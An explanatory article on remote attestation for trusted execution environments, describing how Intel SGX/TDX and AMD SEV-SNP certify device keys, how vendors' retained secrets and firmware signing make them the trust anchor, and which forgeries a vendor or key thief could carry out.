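# Chip vendors and their root keys as the trust anchor of remote attestation

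## How attestation works and what a trust anchor is

In remote attestation, hardware signs a statement of what code it is running so that a distant party can check it. It is used with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose memory and code the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell chips with TEEs, as do companies that build processors from designs licensed from Arm.

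Most of the demand comes from cloud computing. A company that rents a virtual machine runs its program on a cloud operator's computer. The operator's hypervisor, the software that divides one computer among many customers, can ordinarily read and change everything in the customer's memory. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on AMD's version of the technology, point out that cloud providers' usual safeguards, such as background checks and access audits, are only administrative. A TEE uses hardware to block the hypervisor's access. Attestation lets the customer check remotely that this protection is in place, since an operator could otherwise run the program unprotected and claim it was protected. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe other uses in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. A bank's server may refuse to transact with a machine in an unknown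 state, and a manufacturer may release the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only to a device that passes attestation.

The signed statement, or quote, is of little use unless the checker has reason to believe that the signing key is inside a genuine chip. The chip's vendor provides that reason through a chain of signatures that runs from its root key, which is its top signing key, down to the individual chip. Anyone who accepts a quote therefore relies on the vendor and on how well it guards its keys.

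### A deal between two agents

Two rival companies each run a software agent, A and B. The companies have agreed on a deal, such as confidential data in exchange for payment, and on a program that each agent must run while carrying it out. Both companies have read and approved the program, but neither can enter the other's data centre to check that it is running. So each agent will do its part only if it has proof that the other is running the agreed program.

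Researchers already propose arrangements of this sort. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents of different organisations check each other's TEEs without giving sensitive operational data to the other side or to a central checker. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype on AMD processors for a closely related problem, in which several organisations that distrust one another put code and data into a single protected virtual machine. Each organisation's own software checks the machine's quote before handing anything over.

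### Signatures and certificates

Remote attestation relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, or two inputs that give the same output. A hash can therefore stand in for a whole program. To sign messages, a signer has a pair of keys. The private key stays secret and produces signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since.

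A public key alone does not identify its owner. A certificate is a small file that contains the key and its owner's identity, and a certification authority signs it to vouch that the key belongs to that owner. The authority's own key may have a certificate from a higher authority, and so on. The chain must end at a key that the checker accepts without a certificate.

### One attestation, from loading to decision

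In the half of the exchange where A checks B, B's company might, for example, use an AMD server processor with SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE for whole virtual machines. Asad and colleagues think other vendors' designs differ from it mostly in names and firmware interfaces.

Loading comes first. The host software, which A has no reason to trust, supplies B's virtual machine one page of memory at a time. As each page goes in, the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, updates a running hash:

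new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), page address, page type, access permissions)

SHA-384 is a hash function with a 384-bit output. The final digest is the measurement. Each step includes the previous step's result, so changing a single byte, the order of the pages, or their addresses changes the measurement.

The measurement covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel and initial files, the kernel's command line and the processor's state at launch. It leaves out disks that the machine mounts afterwards and code that it downloads. Thijsman and colleagues distinguish four levels of attestation for virtual machines, from the processor (level 1) and the platform firmware (2) through the kernel (3) to the applications (4), and observe that basic deployments concentrate on the lowest two. Company A needs level 4. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust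 from It* (2026) describes a design in which the TEE measures a safety filter and the program around it, but not the developer's agent, which is loaded later. The quote is therefore evidence that the filter ran, but not evidence about the agent's own code. Companies A and B would have to build the agreed program into the launch image, or have measured code check the program's hash before starting it.

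Next A sends B a nonce, a fresh random number. B's virtual machine passes it along when it asks the Secure Processor for a quote, and the signed data includes it, so B's company cannot reuse an old quote. The virtual machine can put 64 bytes of its choice in the request. Thijsman and colleagues' prototype fills them with a 32-byte hash of the nonce and a 32-byte hash of a public key that the virtual machine has generated. The key hash lets A insist on dealing only with the holder of that key. Otherwise, B's company could fetch a good quote from a trustworthy machine and conduct the conversation from a different one.

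As Birkholz and colleagues explain, the nonce shows that the hardware signed the quote after A chose the number, but not when it gathered the facts in the quote. SEV-SNP takes its measurement at launch, so if somebody broke into B's virtual machine through a software bug an hour later, a fresh quote would contain the same measurement.

The Secure Processor then assembles the quote, about a kilobyte of data containing the measurement, the firmware versions, a chip identifier, the 64 bytes, and flags such as whether the launch policy allows debugging. It signs the quote with the device key, which is unique to the chip and derived from a device secret that AMD fixes in the silicon at manufacture.

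A's verifier, the program that checks the quote, fetches the collateral, which is the other signed data it needs. AMD's online Key Distribution Service supplies certificates for the device key, the intermediate key that signed it, and AMD's root key, along with a list of the certificates that AMD has revoked. The verifier checks each signature in the chain, looks for the chip on the revocation list, and then checks the quote's signature against the device key. The root certificate must also match a copy that A's company stored beforehand. Asad and colleagues insist on this because a verifier that trusted whatever root it downloaded would accept a fake one from anyone able to tamper with the connection.

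This establishes only that genuine AMD hardware produced the quote. The verifier checks whether B runs the agreed program by comparing the quote's contents with reference values, the hashes and version numbers it treats as good. The measurement must equal the hash of the agreed image, debugging must be off, the firmware must be no older than the minimum version A's company set, and the nonce must be the one A sent.

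Getting the right hash is hard because A's company has to build the image itself and arrive at exactly the same bytes as B's company. A timestamp inside one file, or a compiler whose output varies from run to run, makes the hashes differ. If B's company wanted to keep its program secret, A's would have no code to build from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that an auditor, possibly a language model inside its own TEE, could inspect the secret code and tie its verdict to the code's hash, so that A needs only the hash. A's company then relies on the auditor's judgement instead of reading the code itself.

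Finally, A decides whether to accept B, using a policy that A's company has to set beforehand. B then runs the same procedure on A. One side must go first, and Birkholz and colleagues note that its evidence normally has to be safe to show to a party it does not yet trust. Going first carries a small but real risk, since a quote that shows an old firmware version helps an attacker choose what to attack.

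Valid quotes from both agents still leave some risk in the deal. A measurement identifies a program but does not guarantee how it behaves, so both agents will carry out any mistake that the two companies overlooked in the agreed code. SEV-SNP also does not guarantee availability. B's host can switch off the virtual machine at any time, including right after A has delivered, so the agreed program has to allow for that.

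### Who plays which part

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical specifications for the internet, defines standard names for the parties in RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues. The names fit any processor design. The RFC calls what a TEE hands over "evidence", which here means the quote.

| Role in RFC 9334 | What the role does | When A checks B |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | B's virtual machine and the AMD chip under it |
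| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign properly | AMD, through the device key's certificate |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values to compare against | The two companies for the program, AMD for the firmware |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence | A's checking software, or an outside service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A |

RFC 9334 names a manufacturer as the typical endorser and reference value provider. The two companies can compute the hash of their own program, but they depend largely on AMD to learn which firmware versions have known flaws.

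A vendor may also act as the verifier by running an online service that checks quotes and signs a verdict. RFC 9334 describes two ways to use such a service. In the passport model, B sends its quote to the service and shows A the verdict. In the background-check model, B gives the quote to A, which forwards it to the service. Either way, A needs only the service's key, which is convenient. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) explain in *TrustMee* that verification software now carries a separate plug-in for each platform, that these plug-ins link large C and C++ libraries, and that a bug in any one of them can compromise the checking of all platforms.

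The drawback of a vendor-run service is that one company makes the chip, certifies its key, publishes the known-good values and judges the result. RFC 9334 permits one entity to hold several roles, but leaves implementers to ensure that their security assumptions still hold when the roles are not separated.

### The trust anchor and the trusted computing base

A's checking stops at its trust anchor, a key that a verifier accepts without further proof and uses to establish trust in all others. *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010) defines a trust anchor more fully as an authoritative entity, represented by a public key and associated data. The verifier checks signatures with the public key, and the associated data limit what the entity is authoritative about. A verifier could therefore accept AMD's root key for AMD's chips only. NIST's online glossary entry for *trust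 anchor* adds that the key is trusted because it was built into the hardware or software, or delivered by a separate secure route, and not because another trusted party vouches for it.

So a key is a trust anchor only where someone has installed it as one. Reddy and Wallace write that anchors have "only local significance". AMD's root key is an anchor for A because A's company put it in the verifier's store. The signature on the root certificate doesn't prove that the key is AMD's, because it was made with the key in the certificate, and anyone can sign a certificate that way with their own key. The usual safeguard is to compare the certificate's hash with one from an authoritative source.

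A's company could in principle pick a narrower anchor. RFC 9334 describes a verifier that stores the device key of one particular machine, so that it trusts a single chip instead of every chip the vendor has certified. That suits a firm checking servers in its own building, but it helps less between rivals, because someone first has to establish that the key belongs to a genuine chip. RFC 9334 offers two ways to do so, checking with the endorser or analysing the device itself. B's device is in B's data centre, so A has to rely on B's chip vendor at least once. If B runs on an Intel chip, A needs Intel's root key, whatever A itself runs on. *AI Identity* (2026) reports on a protocol, CrossGuard, that lets Intel and AMD TEEs attest to each other without shared trust infrastructure, though a quote from an Intel chip still derives its authority from Intel's keys. The anchor is not always a chip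 vendor in the ordinary sense. For Nitro Enclaves, a TEE in Amazon's cloud, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* gives the cloud operator AWS as the anchor.

The trust anchor is what A believes about who signs. It differs from the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry gives much the same definition. Wagner's *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, a set of Berkeley course notes, counts a component as part of the TCB if it could violate the security goals by misbehaving. On B's machine, the TCB includes the processor and its memory encryption, the Secure Processor's firmware, the virtual machine's kernel and the agreed program.

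The chip's protection and the secrecy of the root key can fail independently. If the Secure Processor's firmware has a vulnerability, B's company can access the program's memory even if AMD's root key is safe and every signature is valid. If a thief has the root key, A's verifier will accept a forged attestation even if every chip works as designed. A forged attestation is a quote that verifies although the stated code is not running under the stated protection. A patch can fix the firmware, but if the root key is stolen, every verifier needs a new anchor.

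Asad and colleagues list what a user of SEV-SNP must trust about AMD: that the silicon has no backdoor, the root keys are safe, the firmware has no exploitable holes, and the distribution service supplies authentic certificates. They write that the user ends up with "concentrated trust in one" party where there used to be many. Their list also includes the assumption that whoever physically hosts the machine will not tamper with the chip or the memory bus, and researchers have demonstrated practical attacks by that route. A public cloud host has no obvious stake in the deal between A and B, but if B's company keeps the server on its own premises, A must trust a rival not to tamper with it. Two companies that were serious about this would probably run both agents in a third party's data centre.

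### Four things a vendor may control

A vendor's ability to deceive A depends on what the vendor kept when the chip left the factory and what it still runs.

1. *Device certificates.* Whoever holds the root key, or an intermediate key below it, decides which public keys count as belonging to genuine chips. That includes the ability to certify a key that was never in a chip. An outsider can reach the same result without the root key if the factory is careless, which is why Birkholz and colleagues want an unbroken chain of custody for each public key between the chip and the certificate.

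2. *Device secrets.* RFC 9334 describes two ways of giving a chip its key. The factory can generate the key outside and copy it in, in which case the secret has existed elsewhere, and its safety rests on encryption, locked doors and the factory's own practices. Or the chip can generate the key itself and never release the private half, so that the vendor handles only the public half. Some vendors do keep secrets. For cloud providers that would rather not reveal which physical chip produced a quote, AMD offers an alternative signing key and, according to Asad and colleagues, maintains the seeds for it.

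3. *Firmware approval.* There is a trust anchor inside the machine as well. Reddy and Wallace give firmware as a standard case: a device accepts a new package only if the signature checks out against a key that the device already holds, and in a processor's security firmware that key is the vendor's. This firmware computes the measurement and signs the quote. A vendor that approved dishonest firmware could therefore have a real chip sign a false measurement.

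4. *Status information.* These are the lists of which certificates and versions are valid, outdated or revoked. Reddy and Wallace make the anchor that issues certificates responsible, directly or through a delegate, for reporting their revocation status. Control of the lists does not let anyone forge a signature. It does let a vendor leave a leaked key in good standing by keeping quiet, or shut out an honest machine. If AMD listed B's chip as revoked, A would refuse the deal though B's company had done nothing wrong.

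Whether anybody could notice a fraud depends on whether the vendor holds certificates or device secrets. With certificates alone, a vendor can invent a new chip or attach a new key to an existing chip's identifier, but a company that had saved B's device key from an earlier check would see that the key had changed. With the device secret, the vendor could sign as the chip B has been using all along, and the saved key would match. The questions for Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and the makers of Arm processors are therefore which of the four the vendor holds and whether it could sign as an existing chip.

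## Intel: the certification service behind SGX and TDX

Intel makes two kinds of TEE. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) lets a developer place a program's sensitive code and data in an enclave, a region of memory that the operating system, the hypervisor and the rest of the program cannot read. Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's counterpart to AMD's SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain. If B's company ran its agent in a trust domain, A's verifier would have to follow a chain one link longer than AMD's, because Intel built TDX attestation on its existing SGX machinery.

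### How a trust domain gets a quote

An Intel program called the TDX Module stands between the hypervisor and the trust domains. As the hypervisor loads B's virtual machine, the module hashes the first memory pages, which hold the virtual firmware, into a measurement register. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes four more registers, which software inside the virtual machine can add to after launch:

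new value = SHA-384(old value, new measurement)

One register normally holds measurements of the kernel and its boot parameters, and another holds measurements of applications. B's boot software can record the agreed program's hash in the application register before starting the program, and nothing that runs later can remove the entry. A still has to check the firmware and kernel registers, because malicious boot software could record that hash and then start a different program.

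When A's nonce arrives, B's virtual machine requests a report from the module and supplies 64 bytes of its own choice, as on AMD. The processor adds version numbers and authenticates the report with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Only the same machine can check this authentication, so A cannot check the report itself. A quoting enclave, an SGX enclave on B's host, checks the report and signs it with its own attestation key to produce the quote. This is why Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for TDX operators, requires SGX even on servers that only run virtual machines.

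### From the attestation key to Intel's root

The quoting enclave generates the attestation key itself, on a machine that B's company may own, so A needs a reason to trust the key. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes how the key is certified. The quoting enclave produces a report containing its identity and a hash of the attestation key's public half. A second enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, checks this report and signs it with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). The PCK is Intel's version of the device key, and according to Intel, only enclaves that Intel has signed can access it.

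In the simplest case, a machine with one processor, the PCK comes from a device secret called the root provisioning key, which Intel burns into fuses in the chip. The other inputs are security version numbers, counters that Intel raises when a component receives a security fix. In outline:

PCK = one-way function(root provisioning key, firmware version numbers, certification enclave's version number)

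One processor therefore has many PCKs over its life, one for each combination of versions. In *TEE*, a talk on security updates, Intel engineer Anati (2016) explains that the derivation runs one way so that older versions cannot obtain the keys of newer ones. So B's company cannot skip an update to the microcode (the processor's low-level firmware) and then sign with the patched version's key.

Intel issues a certificate for each PCK. One of two intermediate authorities signs it: the Processor CA for single-processor machines, or the Platform CA for servers designed to take several. The Intel SGX Root CA certifies both authorities. Despite its name, the root also serves TDX, and Intel's reference for the service calls it the "SGX & TDX Root CA". Intel (2020) specifies the same signature algorithm for every certificate, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) on the 256-bit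 curve P-256, with the hash function SHA-256. The lifetimes differ:

| Certificate | What its key signs | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| SGX Root CA | The certificates of the intermediate authorities and of the TCB Signing key | Until 31 December 2049 |
| Platform CA, Processor CA | PCK certificates and lists of revoked ones | About 15 years |
| TCB Signing | Data on which versions are acceptable | About 7 years |
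| PCK | The quoting enclave's report on its attestation key | About 7 years |

The shorter lifetimes have already caused some worry. One TCB Signing certificate was valid from 21 May 2018 to 21 May 2025. As it neared expiry, Kimura, a developer whose attestation system strictly enforces validity dates, asked on Intel's forum whether a replacement was coming. Without one, the system would have had to reject sound machines once the old certificate expired. An Intel moderator replied that Intel had issued a new certificate that day.

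### What the Provisioning Certification Service supplies

Intel distributes collateral through a web service, the Provisioning Certification Service. It supplies four things:

- *PCK certificates*, one for each version level of a given machine.
- *Revocation lists*, which the two intermediate authorities sign. Intel updated these lists after researchers produced fake quotes with a genuine SGX key.
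- *TCB information*, a signed table for each processor model. Each row gives a minimum version number for every component and a status such as up to date or out of date. The verifier starts at the top and stops at the first row whose minimums the machine meets. For TDX it also compares the version numbers of the TDX Module, which it takes from the quote. A machine that meets no row is unsupported.
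- *Enclave identities*, which describe Intel's own quoting enclaves by signer, product number and version. Intel's glossary states only that quoting enclaves are "generally" Intel-signed. A verifier that skipped this check might therefore accept a quoting enclave that B's company had written to sign false reports.

B's host needs only its PCK certificate to make a quote, while A's verifier needs the other three to check it. The verifier can run anywhere, including on a machine without Intel hardware.

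Intel's terms forbid production systems from fetching collateral from the service each time they need it. Operators must keep a local cache, and Intel publishes an open-source program for this. The verification data expires 30 days after download. If Intel's service went down, A's verifier could keep checking quotes against its cached data until that expired. A's company would then have to choose between refusing B's quotes and using old lists, which would omit any chip Intel had revoked since the download.

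Failures closer to the machine take effect sooner. Phala, a cloud operator that rents out protected virtual machines, reported an incident in which the quoting software on one host could not reach its certificate cache. Although the hardware was working, every protected virtual machine on that host lost attestation, and new ones could not start until Phala fixed the fault.

Customers also have to keep up with changes to the service. In the notice *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel gave users of those old versions of the interface until 30 April 2026 to move to the current one, six months longer than Intel had first planned.

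### What Intel keeps

Intel keeps a copy of the root provisioning key, as Johnson, Makaram and two other Intel engineers state in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025), which Intel first put on its website in 2021. Intel uses its copy to calculate each processor's PCK and issue the certificate. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, the copies are stored in a hardware security module in a protected data centre. The article relies on older Intel documents because Intel no longer publishes anything on this key.

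Intel also fuses a second secret, the root sealing key, which enclaves use to encrypt data for storage. Intel says it removes all traces of this key from its systems after burning it into the chip. The heise article describes the PCK as derived from both secrets. This seems to conflict with the engineers' paper, because Intel could not calculate the PCK if it depended on a secret Intel had deleted.

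Because Intel keeps the provisioning key, it can certify a PCK that no chip has used yet. When Intel releases microcode with a higher version number, it can put that number and the provisioning key through the same function the chip uses. The result is the PCK the chip will have once its owner installs the update. Intel can publish the certificate in advance, and the machine never has to contact Intel to prove anything.

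The same ability would allow forgery. A certificate needs only the public half of the PCK, but the chip derives the private half from the same secret, so anyone with the secret and the derivation method can derive it too. A dishonest Intel employee, or a thief with access to the stored keys, could use B's PCK to certify a new attestation key, then use that key to sign a quote with any measurement. If A had saved B's PCK from an earlier deal, it would match. A might notice that the attestation key was different, since the quoting enclave on B's machine generates that key and Intel has no copy. But a quoting enclave can also generate a new key for legitimate reasons, so the change would be weak evidence of forgery.

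Without the sealing key, Intel cannot read what an enclave has stored on disk. This gives A little protection, because a forger who put the hash of its own public key in the false quote would receive A's confidential data directly, without breaking into B's machine.

An outsider can sometimes extract the secret from the chip itself. Security researcher Mark Ermolov read the provisioning key out of a discontinued low-cost Celeron. But that attack requires physical access and yields one chip's key at a time, while Intel's store covers a whole population of processors.

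### Servers with several processors

A server with two processors has two different fused secrets, but software on it must get the same keys whichever processor it runs on. Johnson and colleagues wanted each secret to stay on its chip, so in their design the processors' microcode generates a new set of random platform keys when the machine first starts. Each processor encrypts its own copy of these keys, and the machine stores the encrypted copies in flash memory. The PCK then comes from a platform key instead of from the fuses.

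Intel has never seen these random keys, so it cannot certify anything derived from them until the machine registers. Intel's guide to multi-processor machines sets out the procedure:

1. The microcode writes a platform manifest. This contains the platform keys, encrypted so that only Intel's registration service can read them, and a signature from each processor.
2. The operator sends the manifest to Intel.
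3. The registration service checks the signatures against its database of processor certificates. It also confirms that Intel has not revoked any of the processors and that they are compatible with one another.
4. The service decrypts the platform keys, calculates the PCK's public half and has a certificate issued.

An unregistered machine can still run enclaves but cannot prove anything to a remote party. Intel's TDX guide requires registration for every server with Xeon Scalable processors, including those with only one processor, so B's company could not avoid it by buying a smaller server.

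The operator can choose whether Intel stores the platform keys. In direct registration, the operator sends the manifest to the registration service, which stores the keys, so later certificate requests need only the machine's identifier. In indirect registration, the operator sends the manifest through the Provisioning Certification Service. Intel calculates the PCK, discards the platform keys immediately, and needs the manifest again for each later request. Every PCK certificate from the Platform CA has a CachedKeys field, which is "true" if Intel stored the keys and "false" if it discarded them. To switch from indirect to direct registration, the operator must reset SGX, which creates new platform keys.

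A's company could make it a condition of the deal that the flag reads "false". A thief who copied Intel's database would then find no platform key for B's server. But Intel still handles the decrypted keys whenever a manifest arrives, and nobody outside the company can confirm that it deletes them, because the flag is Intel's own statement in a certificate Intel signs.

The manifest is also a weak point. B's company has to keep its copy, which contains the encrypted platform keys. If the company ever obtained the registration service's decryption key, it could recover its own server's platform keys, calculate the PCK and sign false quotes, even if Intel had discarded its copy of those keys.

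Random platform keys do prevent Intel from calculating a server's future PCKs, even if it stored the earlier platform keys. When the machine first starts with microcode that has a higher security version number, the microcode generates a new random key for that version, and the operator has to send a new manifest before Intel can issue a certificate for it. The operator also has to register the server again after adding a processor or wiping the flash memory.

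In principle, a service other than Intel's could register platforms, but it would still need Intel's processor certificates to tell real processors from fake ones. Each set of platform keys can belong to only one registration service at a time, and switching services requires generating new keys.

### EPID and the end of its attestation service

SGX originally used a different scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). Intel wrote in *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) that it chose EPID to protect users' privacy. Many early SGX machines were personal computers, and an ordinary signature from a device key would let every website recognise the same computer. EPID grouped signing keys, so a quote showed that some member of the group had signed, but not which one.

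To join a group, a machine first proved to Intel's provisioning server that it was genuine and up to date, using a key derived from the fused provisioning secret. Then an enclave on the machine generated the member's private key at random, and a "blind join" protocol let Intel admit the key to the group without learning it. Intel's server kept a backup of the key that only the same enclave on the same machine could decrypt. Anati adds that the machine had to register a new EPID key after every firmware or hardware update with a new security version number.

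Intel could not use this arrangement to sign with an existing member's key. But because Intel ran the groups and knew the secrets that machines used to authenticate themselves, it could have admitted a member that had no chip, and the anonymity that protected users would have hidden the extra member from verifiers. Verifiers also relied on the Intel Attestation Service to check SGX quotes, so Intel could have deceived A simply by having the service return a false answer.

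The replacement, which Intel calls Data Center Attestation Primitives, uses the PCK chain and lets anyone check a quote. Intel said data-centre customers preferred it because it gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure. They got their own verifier, but in exchange they accepted a chain in which Intel can calculate the device key.

On 2 April 2025 Intel shut down all versions of its EPID attestation service. Intel said that many of the products using it were no longer supported and that newer ones worked only with the ECDSA scheme. It advised customers to move to that scheme or to Intel Trust Authority, its online verification service.

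The effect depended on the processor. Xeon Scalable servers from the third generation onwards had never supported EPID, so they were unaffected. Consumer processors with SGX and the smaller Xeon E server processors had all supported it. Intel's *Services to Meet Today's Heightened Security Demands* lists selected Xeon E processors, but no consumer processors, among those its current certification service covers, so some Xeon E machines could switch to that service. Enclaves on consumer processors should still run, because running an enclave does not require attestation, but Intel no longer offers a service that confirms to a remote party that they are genuine.

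### Which controls Intel holds

Intel has all four controls that a vendor may keep. It certifies device keys and publishes the status data that verifiers need to renew every 30 days. It holds device secrets, except for the platform keys that it discards. It approves the firmware by signing the microcode, the TDX Module and the certification enclave.

Because Intel controls the firmware, discarding platform keys is less of a safeguard. Intel could sign an enclave that read the PCK and gave it to the machine's operator. Someone would have to run that enclave on B's server, but B's company would willingly run it if the company itself were trying to cheat.

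Intel could sign as some existing chips without the operator's help. It could do so for a Xeon E server, because the PCK comes from a secret that Intel keeps. It could also do so for a Xeon Scalable server whose certificate has CachedKeys set to "true", but only up to the latest firmware version that the operator has registered. If the flag is "false", Intel would have to keep a platform key that it has promised to delete, or wait for the operator to send the manifest again.

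## AMD: chip keys tied to firmware versions

An Intel quote depends on two Intel enclaves as well as the processor. On AMD chips, the Secure Processor produces the quote alone. It is an Arm microcontroller that starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware, and it signs the quote directly with the device key. AMD calls this key the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) because each chip has a different one for every combination of firmware versions.

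### What SEV-SNP protects

AMD added the protection in stages. The original Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. A later extension also encrypts the contents of the processor's registers whenever the virtual machine pauses. The hypervisor could still tamper with memory it could not read, for example by putting back an old encrypted page. Secure Nested Paging (the SNP in SEV-SNP), introduced with the EPYC 7003 (Milan) server processors, adds a table that records the owner of each page of physical memory. The processor checks this table to stop the hypervisor from altering or swapping the virtual machine's pages.

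The Secure Processor generates the memory encryption keys and loads them into the memory controller over a connection that the hypervisor cannot reach. The hypervisor can send the Secure Processor requests to launch, move or shut down a virtual machine, but never receives a key.

As Asad and colleagues explain, the hypervisor can still see when the virtual machine hands over control and how long its operations take. On older chips it can also look for patterns in the encrypted memory. Newer chips can hide the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, and A can insist on this because the quote shows whether B's launch policy requires it.

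### From AMD's root key to the quote

The chain has three keys, which AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes:

| Key | What it signs | Type | Certificate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Root Key | Its own certificate, the AMD SEV Key's certificate and the revocation list | RSA, 4,096 bits | 25 years |
| AMD SEV Key | VCEK certificates | RSA, 4,096 bits | 25 years |
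| VCEK | Quotes | ECDSA on the 384-bit curve P-384 | 7 years |

Intel has one root for all its SGX and TDX processors, whereas AMD has a separate root and SEV Key for each product generation. The successive generations Milan, Genoa and Turin each have their own, and a smaller line called Siena shares Genoa's. A company that wants to accept all of them must therefore store three roots, but a thief who stole Milan's root key could not use it to certify a fake Turin chip.

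On the first three generations of EPYC, the AMD Root Key that A's verifier trusts for certificates is also the key the chip uses to check firmware at startup. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) examined how the Secure Processor starts up on these chips. The boot ROM, which is code fixed permanently in the silicon, checks the next piece of firmware against the public AMD Root Key. On Milan, this firmware contains another key for checking the SEV firmware that signs quotes.

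### Why AMD gave up the single chip key

Before SEV-SNP, each processor had one Chip Endorsement Key, which depended only on a secret in the chip's fuses. In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) extracted this key from three first-generation EPYC processors by exploiting bugs in the Secure Processor's firmware. AMD published fixes for the bugs, but the processors still accepted any older firmware with a valid AMD signature. An operator could therefore reinstall the faulty version, extract the key and then update again. The key was valid for the life of the processor, so customers had no way to tell whether this had happened.

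With a stolen key, an operator could claim SEV protection on a machine that had none. When a hypervisor moves a virtual machine to another server, the Secure Processor on the old server checks the new server's key and then shares what the new server needs to decrypt the memory. Anyone with a key from any vulnerable chip could pose as the new server and decrypt the memory, even if the old server didn't have the bugs.

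Buhren and colleagues expected more firmware bugs, so they wanted a design that could recover from them. They proposed deriving the chip's key from the chip's secret and firmware versions. AMD's key server would calculate the matching certificate for any versions a customer asked about. SEV-SNP follows a similar model.

### How the chip calculates a VCEK

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) states that the VCEK is derived from secrets unique to the chip and the security version numbers of its firmware. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues worked out the details by decrypting Milan's firmware. Shen and Qin, who extracted the secret from Milan chips using software alone, describe the same method in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). The method may differ on later chips. Turin has one more firmware component, and AMD lists a redesigned Secure Processor for the EPYC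 9006 series that includes Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that holds its first keys.

The method is easiest to follow with a single component, such as the Secure Processor's bootloader. Its version number can run from 0 to 255. The chip treats its 48-byte secret as the value for version 255 and hashes it once for each step down:

value for version v = SHA-384(value for version v + 1)

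The value for version v is therefore the result of 255 − v hashes. If B's bootloader is at version 3, the chip hashes the secret 252 times. If AMD then fixes a flaw and raises the version to 4, the updated chip stops after 251 hashes. Anyone who has the version 4 value can hash it once more to get the version 3 value. Going the other way would require finding an input to SHA-384 that gives a known output, which is infeasible. So an attacker who used the flaw to steal the version 3 value can sign as versions 3, 2, 1 and 0, but not as version 4. If A's company raises its minimum version to 4, it will reject the attacker's signatures.

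AMD lets new firmware calculate old keys so that virtual machines can still read data they stored before an update. A virtual machine can ask the Secure Processor for an encryption key that depends on the VCEK, and use it to protect stored data. In the 2019 proposal, each version's key was independent, so new firmware could not have calculated the old ones.

The host can also install new firmware but have quotes signed with an older version's VCEK for a while, which gives customers time to fetch the new certificates. The Secure Processor will not sign with a key for a version higher than the installed one, so the host can make its firmware look older than it is, but not newer.

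A Milan chip has four such components: the bootloader, the Secure Processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the main cores' microcode. It also has four reserved version numbers. The chip works through all eight in order, and the value it reaches for one gives the starting point for the next:

next starting value = SHA-384(eight zero bytes, value reached)

Without the zero bytes, the next starting value would equal the current component's value for one version lower, and the two chains would overlap. After the eighth component, the firmware hashes once more, expands the result to 56 bytes and converts it into a P-384 private key. The eight chains take at most 2,048 hashes in total, which is very little work for the chip or AMD's servers.

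The order of the components matters because each startup stage passes on only what the next stage needs, and only the boot ROM is supposed to see the original secret. An attacker who takes over a faulty version 3 bootloader can calculate valid keys for that bootloader version combined with any version of the later components, including version 255. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues do not count this as a vulnerability, because the insecure component runs with more privilege than the components whose version numbers the attacker inflates. Still, A's verifier has to enforce a minimum version for every component, since a very new microcode version does not make up for an old bootloader.

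They do criticise the design for making the key depend on the firmware's version number instead of its contents. Only AMD's signature on the firmware connects the number to the code. If AMD signed malicious firmware and labelled it version 255, the chip would give it the key for version 255. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues suggested using a hash of the firmware in the key derivation instead of the version number.

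### The Key Distribution Service

To get B's VCEK certificate from AMD's Key Distribution Service, A's verifier gives the product name, the chip identifier and the version number of each component, all of which it can take from the quote. Milan and Genoa chips have a 64-byte identifier, and Turin chips have an 8-byte random serial number. According to an IETF working group's wiki, the service does not list chips, so a caller must already know the identifier.

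In the wiki's example, the certificate requested for a Milan chip on 16 April 2025 was a 1,350-byte file, valid from 15 April 2025 to 15 April 2032. AMD sets the start date a day early so that a customer whose clock is slightly slow does not reject the certificate. A's verifier has to check that the chip identifier and version numbers in the certificate match those in the quote.

B's host could also fetch the certificate and send it with the quote. This would be safe because the verifier checks AMD's signature wherever the certificate came from. Storing certificates is sensible either way, because the service may reject identical requests made within about ten seconds of each other.

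The service has no equivalent of Intel's signed tables that rate each firmware version, so A's company has to decide which versions are too old, presumably from AMD's security bulletins.

### What AMD has to know about each chip

AMD generates each VCEK certificate on request and does not store it. AMD also writes in its specification that customers can request certificates for firmware versions it has not released yet, to prepare for an update. It is unclear how far ahead they can do this, because the specification also lists an error for version numbers above the latest one.

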